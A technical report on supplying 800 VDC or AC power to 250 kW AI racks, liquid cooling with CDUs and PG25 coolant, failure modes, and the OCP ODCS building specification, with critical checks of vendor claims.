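A 250 kW rack can run on AC instead of 800 VDC. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 Nvidia white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes AC as the default for current sites, including those with Vera Rubin racks. Each rack has four 480-volt feeds of 100 amperes, and any three can carry the load. Each feed delivers up to 83 kW, so three deliver 249 kW, almost the MGX 1.2 maximum. At 415 volts, three would deliver only 216 kW, which covers the rack's 187 kW MaxQ setting but not its 227 kW MaxP setting. A builder outside North America therefore needs to check what happens at full power when one feed fails.

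Nvidia's roadmap keeps 50-volt distribution (54 volts, to be precise) well past 250 kW. Huntington and Tu give a limit of 330 kW for the present generation of rack power equipment and 570 kW for the next, which will have liquid-cooled power shelves. Only the generation after that brings 800 volts into the rack. At 54 volts, 570 kW requires about 10,600 amperes, twice the rating of the MGX 1.2 busbar.

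At higher power levels, the power equipment takes up too much of the rack. A 1 MW rack would need ten of today's 110 kW shelves and a spare, which would fill 33 of the 48 positions and leave too little room for the trays. Its busbar would also carry four times the current of a 250 kW rack's and give off 16 times the heat. Distribution at 50 volts therefore becomes expensive at about 250 kW, when the busbar starts to need liquid cooling, and impractical at around 600 kW.

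Suppliers tend to expect the limit sooner. *Delta Electronics pushes 800V HVDC systems* (Tu, 2026) reports a warning from Delta, a Taiwanese maker of power equipment, that existing AC designs will face fundamental problems within one to two years as racks approach a megawatt. Delta sells the alternative, 800V HVDC, and its warning concerns racks that draw about four times as much power as those in MGX 1.2.

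### The August 2026 plan and the builder's choice

A builder can keep AC all the way to the rack, put 800 VDC cabinets beside the racks, or distribute 800 VDC through the building. In August 2026, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft set out a plan that supports all three. *Tech Titans Outline Their Vision for 800 VDC* (Miller, 2026) reports that the companies gave an update on the plan with OCP at its Asia-Pacific summit in Taipei. They had published a joint white paper in March and version 0.3 of a specification for solid-state transformers in July. More than 80 companies are building to the specifications, according to Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*. *Google, Microsoft and Nvidia back 800V DC standard for AI data centers* (Patrizio, 2026) notes that Amazon Web Services is not among the plan's backers.

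| Design | Where AC becomes DC | Size of one unit | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC to the rack | Power shelves inside the compute rack | 110 kW per shelf | In use |
| Power rack (Option A) | A cabinet beside the compute racks | About 660 kW | Production from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Power centre (Option B) | The end of the row | Up to 2 MW | Third quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
| Power block (Option C) | Outside the hall | 4.8 MW | Direct conversion from medium voltage towards 2029 |

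A *power rack* is the quickest way to bring 800 VDC into an existing AC building. Huntington and Tu describe a 19-inch cabinet that takes in AC through at least twelve 100-ampere cables and can supply two compute racks. Its 800-volt output cables carry 125 amperes each, or 100 kW, so a Vera Rubin rack at full power needs three, plus any spares. Inside the compute rack, a different power shelf converts 800 volts to 54 for the busbar.

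The power rack saves little energy because it leaves the building's transformer and UPS in place and splits the conversion that used to happen in one power shelf between two cabinets. With the values used in the tables above, about 80% of the power would still reach the chip. The power rack also takes up floor space in the row. In return, the operator gains space in the compute rack, room for backup batteries or a second full set of feeds, and a connection for later racks that accept only 800 volts.

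*The power centre.* Larger converters at the end of each row feed an overhead busway, a rigid enclosed conductor that cables can connect to along its length. Huntington and Tu plan for four centres of about 1.6 MW each, any three of which can carry the load. Three centres supply 4.8 MW, enough for 21 Vera Rubin racks at MaxP. The electrical rooms can remain AC, and one hall can contain both AC and DC rows. Suppliers can adapt the rectifiers (the circuits that turn AC into DC) from existing UPS products, so this stage depends less on new technology than the power block does.

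Power blocks, housed in containers outside the building, take in medium voltage and send 800 VDC into the hall through ducts rated at about 6,000 amperes, or 4.8 MW. Four blocks can share a fifth as a reserve. Switching between blocks is simpler than it would be with AC, because DC sources only need matching voltages and don't have to be synchronized.

Sources differ on how soon the power block will eliminate the conventional transformer. Nvidia's August statement describes a unit that converts grid power to 800 VDC in a single step, and Tarre (2026) repeats this in *NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories*. In Huntington and Tu's more detailed account, the first blocks may use an ordinary transformer followed by a rectifier. Single-step conversion needs a solid-state transformer, which changes the voltage with fast electronic switches and a much smaller transformer core. Most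 of these accept about 15,000 volts, but many hyperscale sites use 34,500. According to the white paper, the next generation should arrive towards 2029, so anyone ordering a power block before then should assume that it will contain a conventional transformer.

The savings claimed for the companies' 800 VDC plan are harder to check than the equipment. Patrizio reports that it cuts copper use by 50% to 80%, annual energy-related operating costs by 8% to 12%, and construction costs by $4 million to $8 million per 10 MW, but does not explain who calculated these figures. The copper figure looks too high for the building's wiring, because the saving is only about 55% even against a 415-volt system with a full-size neutral wire. The energy figure is roughly twice the saving calculated from the tables above, though lower conversion losses also reduce the cooling load a little.

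The construction figure is more plausible. Nexithon Technologies reports a modelled saving of 13% on electrical equipment. If that equipment costs about $40 million for 10 MW, a rough but common assumption, the saving would be about $5 million. But Huntington and Tu list a full study of cost, reliability and lifetime, intended to "establish a compelling business case", among the work still to do. Builders therefore have to decide whether to adopt the change before Nvidia has shown that it pays for itself.

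AC is the safer choice for a hall that will hold only Vera Rubin racks, because electricians and inspectors already know the equipment. A builder who expects much denser racks within the life of the hall can still start with AC and leave floor space at the row ends and room overhead for a busway. Power racks suit an operator who has to accommodate an 800-volt rack in an existing building. A native design makes most sense for a large site opening near the end of the decade with a tenant already committed to racks above about 600 kW.

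StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* notes that storage, network switches, cooling and management systems stay on AC in the hybrid design. Even operators that embrace 800 VDC will therefore run two electrical systems, each with its own spares and procedures.

### Visionbay's K-1

Visionbay's K-1 design is the announced example of the power-centre approach. ServerNews' *Visionbay.ai разработала типовой проект ИИ-фабрики с питанием 800 В DC* (2026) identifies Visionbay as a unit of Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also assembles Nvidia's racks. The design converts AC to DC centrally for each cluster and distributes 800 VDC to the racks. Vertiv supplies the power and cooling systems. An operator can repeat the cluster as a standard module and add 800 VDC in stages where it is most useful.

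K-1 is a plan, and Visionbay has not announced measured results or a finished site. Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai subsidiary begins commercial operations of 5MW AI cluster* (2026) reports that Visionbay began running a 5 MW cluster in July, with more than 90% of its capacity in use. The cluster shows that Visionbay can find customers and run a site, but it does not test K-1's power design because it uses Nvidia's older HGX B300 systems. Foxconn also planned to use 800 VDC at its Kaohsiung-1 AI centre, according to Converge Digest. The similar name suggests a link to K-1, but Foxconn has not confirmed one.

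The timetable depends largely on the power centres, which Nvidia expects in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Vertiv is already selling smaller units and announced an extension of its 800 VDC range on 17 November (Vertiv, 2026). ServerNews' *Vertiv дополнила серию решений для электропитания 800 В DC* (2026) describes the power rack that Vertiv introduced in May, which holds 30 replaceable modules of 30 kW each. Visionbay could therefore start with cabinets beside the racks if the larger converters arrive late, but it would lose the floor space that the central design is supposed to save.

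### Mount Diablo and plus-and-minus 400 volts

Google, Meta and Microsoft began a parallel effort, Mount Diablo, before the August plan. It also moves the power supplies from the compute rack to a cabinet beside it. Lockwood describes it as a design for racks above 500 kW. Converge Digest's *Google pushes 1 MW AI rack power architecture and liquid cooling blueprint* reports that Google presented it in 2025 with a ±400-volt supply for racks of up to 1 MW. Google chose that voltage partly because makers of electric cars already buy suitable parts in large numbers.

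The two approaches differ in their wiring. According to Flex's *Megawatt racks are coming* (2026), Nvidia's cable has a conductor at 800 volts, a return conductor (which Flex calls neutral) and an earth wire. The Mount Diablo cable has one conductor at plus 400 volts, one at minus 400, a neutral and an earth. A load connected between plus and minus receives 800 volts from either cable, so the main conductors carry the same current and need the same amount of copper.

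The extra wire allows equipment to run on 400 volts, but the two halves then have to stay in balance. In the NVIDIA Developer Forums' *NVIDIA 800 V HVDC Architecture Will Power the Next Generation*, one contributor argued that plus-and-minus 400 volts is much safer and makes connectors and cables easier to find. Another replied that a single 800-volt conductor is easier to protect because one electronic breaker is enough.

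Nvidia's system and Mount Diablo may turn out to differ little in safety. Huntington and Tu are considering four ways to earth Nvidia's system, and they see several advantages in connecting its electrical midpoint to earth through a large resistor. Each conductor would then normally be 400 volts from earth, as in Mount Diablo. In either system, if one conductor touches earth, the other rises to 800 volts from earth, so the insulation has to withstand 800 volts.

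By the end of 2026 the two camps agreed on the total voltage but not on every connection. According to AAP's *Realizing the Open Data Center Ecosystem Vision*, the Mount Diablo specification already allowed either arrangement in October 2025. Google and Microsoft now back the 800 VDC plan with Nvidia, and Delta and Vertiv offer converters that can supply either version. A buyer who switches versions can probably keep the converter cabinet, but the cables, connectors, breakers and earthing may have to change. An order for "800 volts" therefore also needs to specify the version.

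### How 800-volt systems fail

Electric arcs are harder to stop with direct current (DC) than with alternating current (AC). When a connector works loose, current can jump the gap through hot, ionised air. An AC arc can go out each time the current falls to zero, which happens 100 or 120 times a second. DC has no such interruptions, so the arc can continue until it burns through the connector. An arc in series with the rack doesn't raise the current much, so an ordinary breaker may never trip. Huntington and Tu propose temperature sensors in the connectors and detectors that pick up the arc's high-frequency electrical noise.

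The connector also prevents staff from unplugging a live cable. A switch in the supply closes only after the plug has locked into the rack, and the release handle opens the switch before it frees the plug. But a heavy fault can weld the switch's contacts together and leave the cable live, so technicians still have to test for voltage before they touch anything.

A short circuit on one rack's branch can pull down the voltage on the whole busway and leave neighbouring racks without enough power. A mechanical breaker may need up to 20 milliseconds to clear the fault. To keep running for that long, a rack at 227 kW needs about 4,500 joules of stored energy, unless it has a second feed. Solid-state breakers use semiconductors to cut the current in less than a millisecond, but supply, certification and cost still limit their use. Huntington and Tu therefore expect mechanical breakers to protect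 most branches in the first systems.

Two safety measures can also conflict. Electronic converters can limit the current they feed into a fault, which makes an arc flash (an explosive release of heat from a short circuit) less severe. But a mechanical breaker trips quickly only when the current is far above normal, so too low a limit can delay it. Engineers have to choose the converter's current limit and the breaker's trip setting together, and check them again whenever a different supplier's converter enters the system.

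Mixing equipment from different suppliers can make even a working system unstable. A rack's power supplies draw constant power, so they take more current when the voltage dips, which can lower the voltage further. A poorly matched converter or a long busway may then cause the voltage to oscillate. Huntington and Tu plan to set the first limits by simulation and then test complete power paths with equipment from several makers. Until those tests are finished, a buyer who combines brands should ask for a stability study of the exact layout.

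Solid-state transformers for medium voltage need silicon carbide switches that can withstand 3,300 volts or more, and these are scarce. According to Borecraft's *Why 600kW GPU racks force the 800VDC power transition* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI assistance, they are only now reaching the market, with Wolfspeed starting to sell a 10,000-volt version as a bare chip in March 2026. The post is a weak source for market conditions, but its account fits Nvidia's late date for direct conversion. Power racks and power centres need less specialised parts.

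Electrical codes may delay a project more than the parts do. A power rack can already be certified under UL 62368-1, a safety standard for IT equipment, because its 800-volt wiring runs only between neighbouring cabinets. Power centres and power blocks put 800 volts into the building's own wiring, where busways, breakers and connectors need their own certificates. Borecraft expects every installation before 2029 to need its own approval from local authorities. Large cloud companies have the resources for that, but a smaller colocation provider may face an inspector who has never seen such a system and has no accepted method for calculating its arc-flash risk.

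Nvidia named safety, standards and workforce training as open problems in a text carried by AIwire (2025), and its 2026 white paper still lists training for inspectors and commissioning teams as work in progress. Electricians who know AC halls have to learn to isolate a DC circuit with several sources, wait for capacitors to discharge, and find a first earth fault before a second one causes a short circuit. A builder should include that training in the schedule, because a finished hall cannot open until enough people are qualified to work on it.

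Few sites can yet provide operating experience. *China may have just solved AI's biggest bottleneck* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the Chinese energy company Envision has put an 800-volt DC system into commercial operation, which the company presents as a world first. The system supplies AI workloads at a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. EconoTimes' *Envision Activates 800 V DC System for AI Workloads in China* (2026), citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, adds that workers were still completing and testing the first phase.

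## Removing the heat of a 250 kW rack

A full rack gives off as much heat as 125 domestic fan heaters. The cooling system has to carry that heat outdoors without interruption, because chips this powerful slow down or shut off within seconds if their coolant stops flowing.

### How much air or water a rack needs

Engineers size the pipes and pumps from one equation:

heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

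The specific heat of air, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by 1 °C, is about 1 kilojoule. Removing 250 kW with air that warms by 15 °C therefore takes almost 17 kg, or 14 cubic metres, of air every second. That air would have to average more than 10 metres per second through the front of a 600 mm wide rack, and the trays would block most of the opening. Faster fans are impractical because their power rises with the cube of their speed. Google (2025) reported that the pumps for a liquid-cooled generation of its AI chips used less than 5% of the power that fans would have needed.

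A given volume of water carries about 4,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air, according to StorageReview's *Inside Google's Plan to Deliver 1MW Racks and Cool Them Too*. Its specific heat is 4.18 kilojoules, so with a 10 °C rise a full rack needs:

250 ÷ (4.18 × 10) = 5.98 kg per second

That is roughly 360 litres a minute. Nvidia also expects a rise of about 10 °C. Its June 2026 blog post, *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, describes coolant that reaches the chips at up to 45 °C and leaves at roughly 55 °C. The coolant is PG25, a mix of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, which holds slightly less heat than water. The cooling equipment maker Trane Technologies (2026) lists 1,004 kW for 1,500 litres of PG25 a minute at a 10 °C rise. Scaled down to 250 kW, that is about 375 litres a minute, 4% more than with water.

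| Temperature rise | Water, litres per minute | PG25, litres per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 360 | 375 |
| 15 °C | 240 | 250 |
| 20 °C | 180 | 185 |

A larger temperature rise saves pumping power. Increasing the rise from 10 to 15 °C cuts the flow by a third, and because pump power in a given pipe grows roughly with the cube of the flow, the pumps need only about 30% as much power. But the coolant then leaves the rack at 60 °C, and the parts near the end of its path run hotter. In the OCP draft *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, Yaroch and Miller expect loops to run at 40 to 60 °C and advise rechecking seals and plastics above 60 °C.

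The flow also explains why the rack's main coolant coupling grew from one inch to two. At 375 litres a minute, PG25 moves through a two-inch opening at about 3 metres per second. It would have to move through a one-inch opening at about 12 metres per second, which wears the metal and wastes pump power.

### From the cold plate to the outdoor air

Heat passes from the chip into a cold plate, where coolant flows through channels often narrower than a millimetre. The warm coolant leaves the tray through a blind-mate coupling, runs down the rack manifold and returns to the coolant distribution unit (CDU). There, thin metal plates transfer the heat to the building's water without letting the two liquids mix. *Leak Detection and Intervention*, an OCP paper by Berktold, Gullbrand and colleagues, calls the rack side the technology cooling system and the building side the facility water system. Keeping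 the two loops apart protects the cold plates from dirt in the building's pipes.

The building's water then releases the heat outdoors. A dry cooler, a large radiator with fans, does this without using up water. A cooling tower evaporates water, so it can cool the building's water below the air temperature. A chiller, a refrigeration machine, works in any weather but uses far more electricity.

Each transfer of heat costs a few degrees. The gap between the building water entering a CDU and the coolant leaving it is the *approach temperature*. With an approach of 3 °C in the CDU and 5 °C in the dry cooler, and equal flows on both sides of the CDU, the hottest day that a Vera Rubin site could handle without chillers would look like this:

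| Point in the loop | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Outdoor air | 37 °C |
| Building water entering the CDU | 42 °C |
| Coolant entering the rack | 45 °C |
| Coolant leaving the rack | 55 °C |
| Building water returning to the dry cooler | 52 °C |

Trane's unit has an approach of 4 °C, which would lower the outdoor limit to 36 °C.

### Choosing and sharing CDUs

CDUs range from units inside a rack to units that serve several rows. Supermicro sells an in-rack model of up to 250 kW, just enough for one full MGX 1.2 rack, and an in-row model of up to 1.8 MW. In-rack units take up slots in the rack, but a failure affects only that rack. Larger units leave those slots free, and several can share a spare.

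The choice also determines who maintains the coolant. In *Consensus and confusion in liquid cooling maintenance*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, Davis (2026) found that the IT team usually owns in-rack CDUs, which the server maker often fills and warrants. With large CDUs, the building's staff own the unit and supply coolant up to the rack manifold, where the IT team takes over. Most large deployments work this way, commonly with one or two spare CDUs for each group. At a colocation site, the landlord is responsible for the coolant up to the manifold and the tenant is responsible beyond it, so the lease has to specify who pays when dirty coolant blocks a cold plate.

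Halls without a building water loop can use Brazos, a rack-mounted system from Google Cloud that cools liquid with room air and can be installed one rack at a time. The room's air conditioning still has to remove the heat, so Brazos suits a few racks in an old hall better than rows of 250 kW racks.

### Google's Deschutes

Google has released a design for a large CDU, Project Deschutes, which any manufacturer can build. The CDU has a capacity of 2,000 kW at a flow of 500 US gallons (1,890 litres) a minute and an approach of 3 °C, according to *Project Deschutes*, a presentation by a Google engineer (Kabbani, 2025). It accepts water or PG25 and can stand in the row or elsewhere. Google used OCP to publish the specification and the tests a product must pass, and eight companies, including Boyd, Delta, nVent and Vertiv, have shown prototypes.

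With PG25 and the 10 °C temperature rise that Nvidia describes, a unit with a stated capacity of 2,000 kW can cool only five 250 kW racks, rather than eight. Its flow of 1,890 litres a minute carries about 1,265 kW under those conditions, and reaching the stated capacity requires a rise of about 15 °C. A hall of 20 full racks would therefore need four working units and a spare, instead of three and a spare.

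Kabbani lists a power consumption of 74 kW. That is probably a maximum, because pumping the stated flow at 80 to 90 psi (about 6 bar) takes less than 20 kW before pump and motor losses. The electrical design should still reserve the full 74 kW. Nidec's product page, *Coolant Distribution Unit*, lists the filled weight of its Deschutes unit as 3,130 kg and specifies 1.2 metres of free space at both front and rear. The unit loads the floor about as heavily as a GB200 rack.

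### How warm the coolant can be

Warmer coolant lets dry coolers run without chillers on more days of the year. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modelled cooling in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. With coolant at 45 °C, dry coolers could run without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year on 77% of the world's land. At 40 °C, the share was 71%. Avoiding chillers in every climate zone required coolant at 49 °C, or 33 °C with evaporative cooling. The model uses weather from a typical year, so a builder has to plan for hotter years.

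A data centre that needs chillers only rarely still bears much of their cost. Ali Heydari, Nvidia's head of cooling, expects some climates to need them for "maybe 1% of the year", or about 88 hours. The owner must nevertheless buy the chillers and reserve electricity for them on the hottest afternoons, when the grid is often under the most strain.

Temperature labels can mislead buyers because Nvidia's 45 °C refers to the coolant entering the rack, while ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, classifies sites by the temperature of the building's water. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) notes that the warmer ASHRAE classes need chips and cold plates rated for those temperatures. In the W45 class, building water may reach 45 °C. A CDU that supplies coolant 3 °C warmer than the building water would then send it to the rack at 48 °C, too warm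 for a Vera Rubin rack. Lenovo likewise pairs building water of 40 to 45 °C with rack coolant of 45 to 50 °C in its top cooling tier. Supermicro rates its in-row CDU for water only up to 40 °C.

Future tenants may need cooler liquid. Vertiv's *A roadmap for the future chip coolant temperature* describes a proposal by OCP members, including AMD, Intel, Meta and Nvidia, to settle on a coolant temperature of 30 °C. With the approach temperatures assumed above, a dry cooler could cool the liquid to that temperature only when the outdoor air is at or below 22 °C. A colocation provider that omits chillers should therefore leave enough space, pipe connections and electrical capacity to add them later.

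Warm coolant can also increase the power that the chips draw, because hot transistors leak more current. Zhang and colleagues combined their model with measurements from a GPU running a training job, and found that total energy use with evaporative systems was lowest at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco, well below the temperatures that minimised cooling energy. Leakage improves the usual efficiency measure, PUE, even though it increases energy use, because PUE is a site's total energy divided by the energy of its computers, and leakage adds to both. Nvidia says Rubin chips keep full performance with 45 °C coolant, but Zhang and colleagues found it unclear whether the chips' power draw stays constant.

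### Nvidia's water and energy claims

Nvidia claims that dry coolers can reduce a Vera Rubin site's cooling water use from about 2.6 million US gallons per megawatt a year to almost nothing in favourable climates. Its sustainability chief, Josh Parker, told Axios in June 2026 that the water problem was "largely solved" (*Nvidia says AI's water challenge is largely solved*, 2026). In October, *Nvidia focuses on water and power consumption with DSX platform* (Gibson, 2026) reported a saving of 54 million litres per day at two gigawatts, which is the June per-megawatt estimate multiplied by 2,000.

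The baseline is reasonable for a site that evaporates water all year. It equals about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to the median of 1.2 that Zhang and colleagues modelled, with a range from 0.38 to 2.63. But many builders would not choose such a system today. Microsoft announced in August 2024 that its new data centres would stop using water for cooling (Fortune, 2026). In Zhang and colleagues' model, hybrid coolers that spray water only when the air is above 30 °C cut the median by 98%. These figures exclude the water that power stations use.

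Nvidia says that a 50-megawatt site can save over $4 million a year in energy and water by moving to liquid cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that buys 5.7 megawatts of continuous power, more than a tenth of the site's load. Nvidia must therefore be comparing against an air-cooled site that spends heavily on cooling. Zhang and colleagues independently estimate that liquid cooling uses 25% to 56% less cooling energy than a fairly efficient air-cooled design.

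These are all calculations. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Says DSX Can Expand Europe’s AI Capacity Within Power Limits* (2026) describes the two-gigawatt site as hypothetical. The measured results it reports, from the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, are for software that allocates power. Zhang and colleagues' work draws on independent measurements of how the GPU responds to warmer coolant, but on hardware older than Rubin. Meter readings from a Vera Rubin site over a full summer would test Nvidia's claims directly.

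### Keeping the coolant clean

Pure deionised water carries heat better than PG25 and is easier to pump. Davis found that operators still prefer PG25, partly because building staff already know it from chilled-water systems. Deionised water also picks up metal from the parts it touches, so it needs closer monitoring and treatment.

PG25 works only within narrow limits. Yaroch and Miller give a pH between 8.0 and 10.5 and a glycol content of 24.5% to 27.5%, which keeps bacteria from multiplying. The fluid also needs corrosion inhibitors that match the metals in the loop. Their list of acceptable metals includes copper, stainless steel and low-zinc brass. EPDM, a rubber commonly used for seals, can release sulphate into the coolant if its maker cured it with sulphur. Topping up the loop with tap water dilutes the glycol and the inhibitors, and adds chloride, which promotes corrosion.

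### How cooling fails

When the pumps stop, the coolant in each cold plate stops flowing and heats up. If a plate and its coolant absorb 400 joules per degree (an assumed value), a 2,300-watt GPU warms them by almost 6 °C per second. The chip heats faster. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* says a high-power chip can reach its limit in less than a second, though Vertiv sells the backup power it recommends. Better data may come from measurements of partial and full flow loss that ASHRAE has commissioned, but these cover chips of up to 1,000 watts, less than half the power of a Rubin GPU.

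Operators usually notice falling clock speeds first, as the chips throttle to prevent heat damage. If only one tray is short of coolant, its GPUs run hotter than those in other trays at the same power, and a training job spread over thousands of GPUs may slow to the speed of those few.

A failure of the outdoor heat-rejection plant leaves more time, provided that the CDU pumps keep running. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* notes that a power cut stops this plant at once, while the servers keep running on batteries and producing heat. The liquid in the pipes absorbs some of that heat, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) describes designs that add a small storage tank. The loop needs about 15,000 litres to absorb the heat of a 5 MW hall for one minute with a temperature rise of 5 °C. The pumps must also run on batteries during that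 minute to deliver the stored coolant to the chips.

Slow leaks can go unnoticed for months. Berktold and colleagues describe a US national laboratory where cheap O-rings let out too little coolant to trigger the alarm. Staff kept refilling the loop until a closer investigation found the cause. They then replaced the O-rings and moved the detection cable nearer to the joints. At another installation, quick disconnects leaked because workers had connected and separated them so often during testing. Using a test rack for trial insertions of trays, or replacing the seals afterwards, can prevent this.

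Automatic valves limit the damage from a leak, but a false alarm cuts off cooling to a healthy rack. The control system has to reduce or disconnect a rack's power when its valve closes. Data Center Post advises operators to make sure they can isolate one rack without stopping the whole cooling loop.

Other faults develop inside closed pipes. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* summarises a May 2026 bulletin from ASHRAE's data centre committee. Welding and grinding damage the oxide film that protects stainless steel. Unless the contractor restores the film with a chemical treatment called passivation, iron enters the coolant and collects in the cold plates' channels. The pressure drop across the plates then rises, flow falls, and the affected chips get warmer. Testing coolant samples in a laboratory can reveal corrosion earlier, by detecting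 dissolved metal or a change in pH.

Trapped air makes pumps noisy, speeds up corrosion and reduces heat transfer. It may appear weeks after a successful start, because the coolant releases gas most readily at temperatures the loop reaches only under heavy load. Vents at the high points and a separator on the warm return pipe remove it.

### Testing before the racks arrive

Contractors should flush new pipework before connecting any cold plates. Yaroch and Miller suggest starting with filters of about 50 microns to catch metal shavings and scale, then switching to the final filters of 5 to 25 microns. After filling the loop, the contractor sends a coolant sample to a laboratory. ASHRAE's bulletin advises taking another sample after a vacuum fill, which removes air but can partly separate the glycol from the water.

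The bulletin cites a safety standard that requires pressure testing at 1.5 times the maximum working pressure. It also calls for engineers to model the surges that occur when equipment connects or disconnects. Relief valves must open before the pressure reaches the rack's limit. This matters with a CDU as powerful as Deschutes, whose pumps can add 80 to 90 psi to the pressure already in the loop.

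Liquid-cooled heaters can then stand in for the racks at full load. Data Center Post also recommends simulating faults, including a dead controller, a failed sensor and a pressure surge. In the most useful trial, engineers cut power to a working pump and the outdoor plant while the heaters stay on. They record how far the flow drops and how fast the supply temperature rises, and compare both with the time the servers can run before throttling. Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory* reports that ASHRAE wants operators to be able to move work to other machines within that time, calculated for the worst failure the design is meant to survive.

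## Designing the building to a common specification

A provider that starts designing a large data centre in early 2027 would open it around 2029, when Nvidia will probably be selling racks two or three generations newer than Vera Rubin. If the building lasts 25 years and tenants replace their hardware every five years, it will house five sets of racks.

The table compares buildings that house 100 MW of computing load at two rack densities. It assumes 3 square metres for each rack and its share of the aisles, an illustrative value.

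| | 10 kW racks | 250 kW racks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of racks | 10,000 | 400 |
| Floor for racks and aisles | 30,000 m² | 1,200 m² |
| Average load on that floor | 3.3 kW per m² | 83 kW per m² |
| Heat to remove | 100 MW | 100 MW |

The 400 dense racks would fit in the area of an Olympic swimming pool. The transformers, pumps and outdoor coolers don't shrink with them, so electrical and cooling plant takes up most of such a site. Small errors in the hall also have larger effects. An undersized pipe branch at one rack position can put 250 kW out of use, equal to the load of 25 conventional racks.

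### From the open letter to version 0.7

In an open letter in October 2025, Google, Meta and Microsoft asked the rest of the industry to work on common designs. OCP launched the Open Data Center for AI initiative at about the same time. Converge Digest reported that the three companies backed it to align standards for power, cooling and telemetry (the measurements that equipment sends to control systems). The stated goal was a "fungible" data centre, one whose halls can take different AI systems without being redesigned for each. Executives from Google, Nvidia and Oracle promoted the same idea on stage that month, according to Fierce Network's *OCP puts the 'fun' in 'fungible data centers'* (2025).

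The initiative extended an OCP programme, Open Systems for AI, which had started with two projects, on CDUs and building-level power distribution. Futuriom's *AI Changed the Datacenter Rules, as Seen at OCP Summit* (2025) reports OCP's view that neoclouds, young companies that rent out GPUs, had grown too quickly to work on common designs, and that OCP could help.

Several hardware designs were already available to build on, including Google's Deschutes CDU and the Mount Diablo power rack. Another, Meta's Clemente, shows how hard it is to make data halls fungible. The Open Compute Project describes it as a one-rack-unit compute tray that holds two of Nvidia's GB300 boards. Meta puts the trays in an Open Rack with a power cabinet beside it. Liquid cools the processors and the switch, and air cools everything else. A hall laid out for Nvidia's own GB300 racks may therefore have no floor space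 for Meta's power cabinets, even though both designs use the same chips.

In April 2026 OCP announced a batch of approved contributions, and noted that several addressed problems from the open letter. The list in Open Compute Project's *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* includes the following:

- Open Rack Wide, a larger rack format for AI systems
- telemetry methods that connect computing equipment with the building's control systems
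- requirements for Ethernet links inside groups of AI processors
- reference architectures for whole clusters
- an architecture for chiplets, small pieces of silicon that chipmakers combine in one package

Most of these concern equipment inside the hall. An architect could take rack dimensions from Open Rack Wide, and a controls engineer could use the telemetry work, but neither had a common design for the building until the ODCS provided one in October.

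### What ODCS v0.7 covers

DIGITIMES's *AI巨擘共推OCP資料中心建物規範 台廠迎接800VDC與液冷新商機* (2026) reports that AMD, Google, Meta and Nvidia have issued their first joint building specification through OCP. 林 (2026) explains in *NVIDIAがOCPで「Vera Rubin」ラック設計を公開、800V給電や光通信標準化へ* that Nvidia would want one because, by late 2026, electrical equipment, coolant pipes, optical parts and the time needed to set up and test clusters were holding back new sites more than GPU production was.

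Public summaries, such as IT之家's *OCP峰会：英伟达开放Vera Rubin架构助力全球AI工厂* (2026), name the subjects of the ODCS and leave out its figures. They don't give its rack power classes, its pipe sizes or the clauses that a compliant site must meet, so a provider has to take those from the specification itself before relying on it. Differences between current designs suggest what to look for:

| Question to settle in the specification | Why the answer matters |
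|---|---|
| Which rack power classes does it define? | The same 20 MW fills 167 racks at 120 kW, 80 at 250 kW or 33 at 600 kW |
| What supply does each row receive? | Racks may need 415 or 480 volts AC, 800 VDC, or plus-and-minus 400 volts |
| Does a coolant temperature refer to the rack or to the building's water? | The two differ by 3 or 4 °C, which can decide whether the site needs chillers |
| What is the minimum coolant flow per kilowatt? | It sets the size of the pipes and the number of CDUs |
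| How wide, deep and heavy may a rack be? | It fixes the row spacing, the doors and the floor |
| Which clauses are mandatory? | Two halls could both follow the document and still accept different racks |

The question about width matters in practice because AMD is participating. AMD (2025) based its Helios rack on Open Rack Wide, a double-wide format that Meta had introduced. Nvidia's GB200 frame is 600 mm wide. If a double-wide rack takes about 1,200 mm, a 12-metre row holds 20 of Nvidia's racks or 10 of AMD's, with pipe and power connections at different intervals. A layout that suits both companies has to include both spacings or leave the spacing to the builder.

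A version number below 1.0 normally means that the publishers still expect to make changes. Changes are a bigger problem for builders than for programmers, because builders can't update a slab or a buried pipe. Contracts should therefore name version 0.7 and state who pays if a later version changes a dimension. The specification also has no track record, because no one could have designed and finished a large building to it in the weeks since October.

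Compliant equipment may also take a while to appear. DIGITIMES expects the specification to create business for makers of power and cooling equipment in 2027, so a provider that orders earlier will have few products to compare. Microsoft signed the open letter but is not a publisher of the ODCS, so a provider that hopes to rent to Microsoft should ask it separately for its requirements.

### Nvidia's DSX reference designs

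Nvidia has its own, more detailed blueprints. In 2025 it introduced DSX, a design for gigawatt-scale sites. Tom's Hardware said at the time that the design would let inexperienced companies build AI factories from scratch with hardware from Nvidia and its partners. A version for Vera Rubin followed. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia releases Vera Rubin DSX AI factory design with broad support*, the documents for this version describe good practice for designing, building and running the power, cooling and control systems, and builders can choose how much of the accompanying software to use.

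Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* describes the cooling system in detail. A central utility building sends warm water to the CDUs and cooler water to air handlers for the data halls and occupied rooms, so the site still needs some air cooling even though the trays have no fans. The CDUs stand in a gallery beside the hall and share large pipes, which reduces the number of units. Each group has one spare, so staff can service a unit while the racks keep running.

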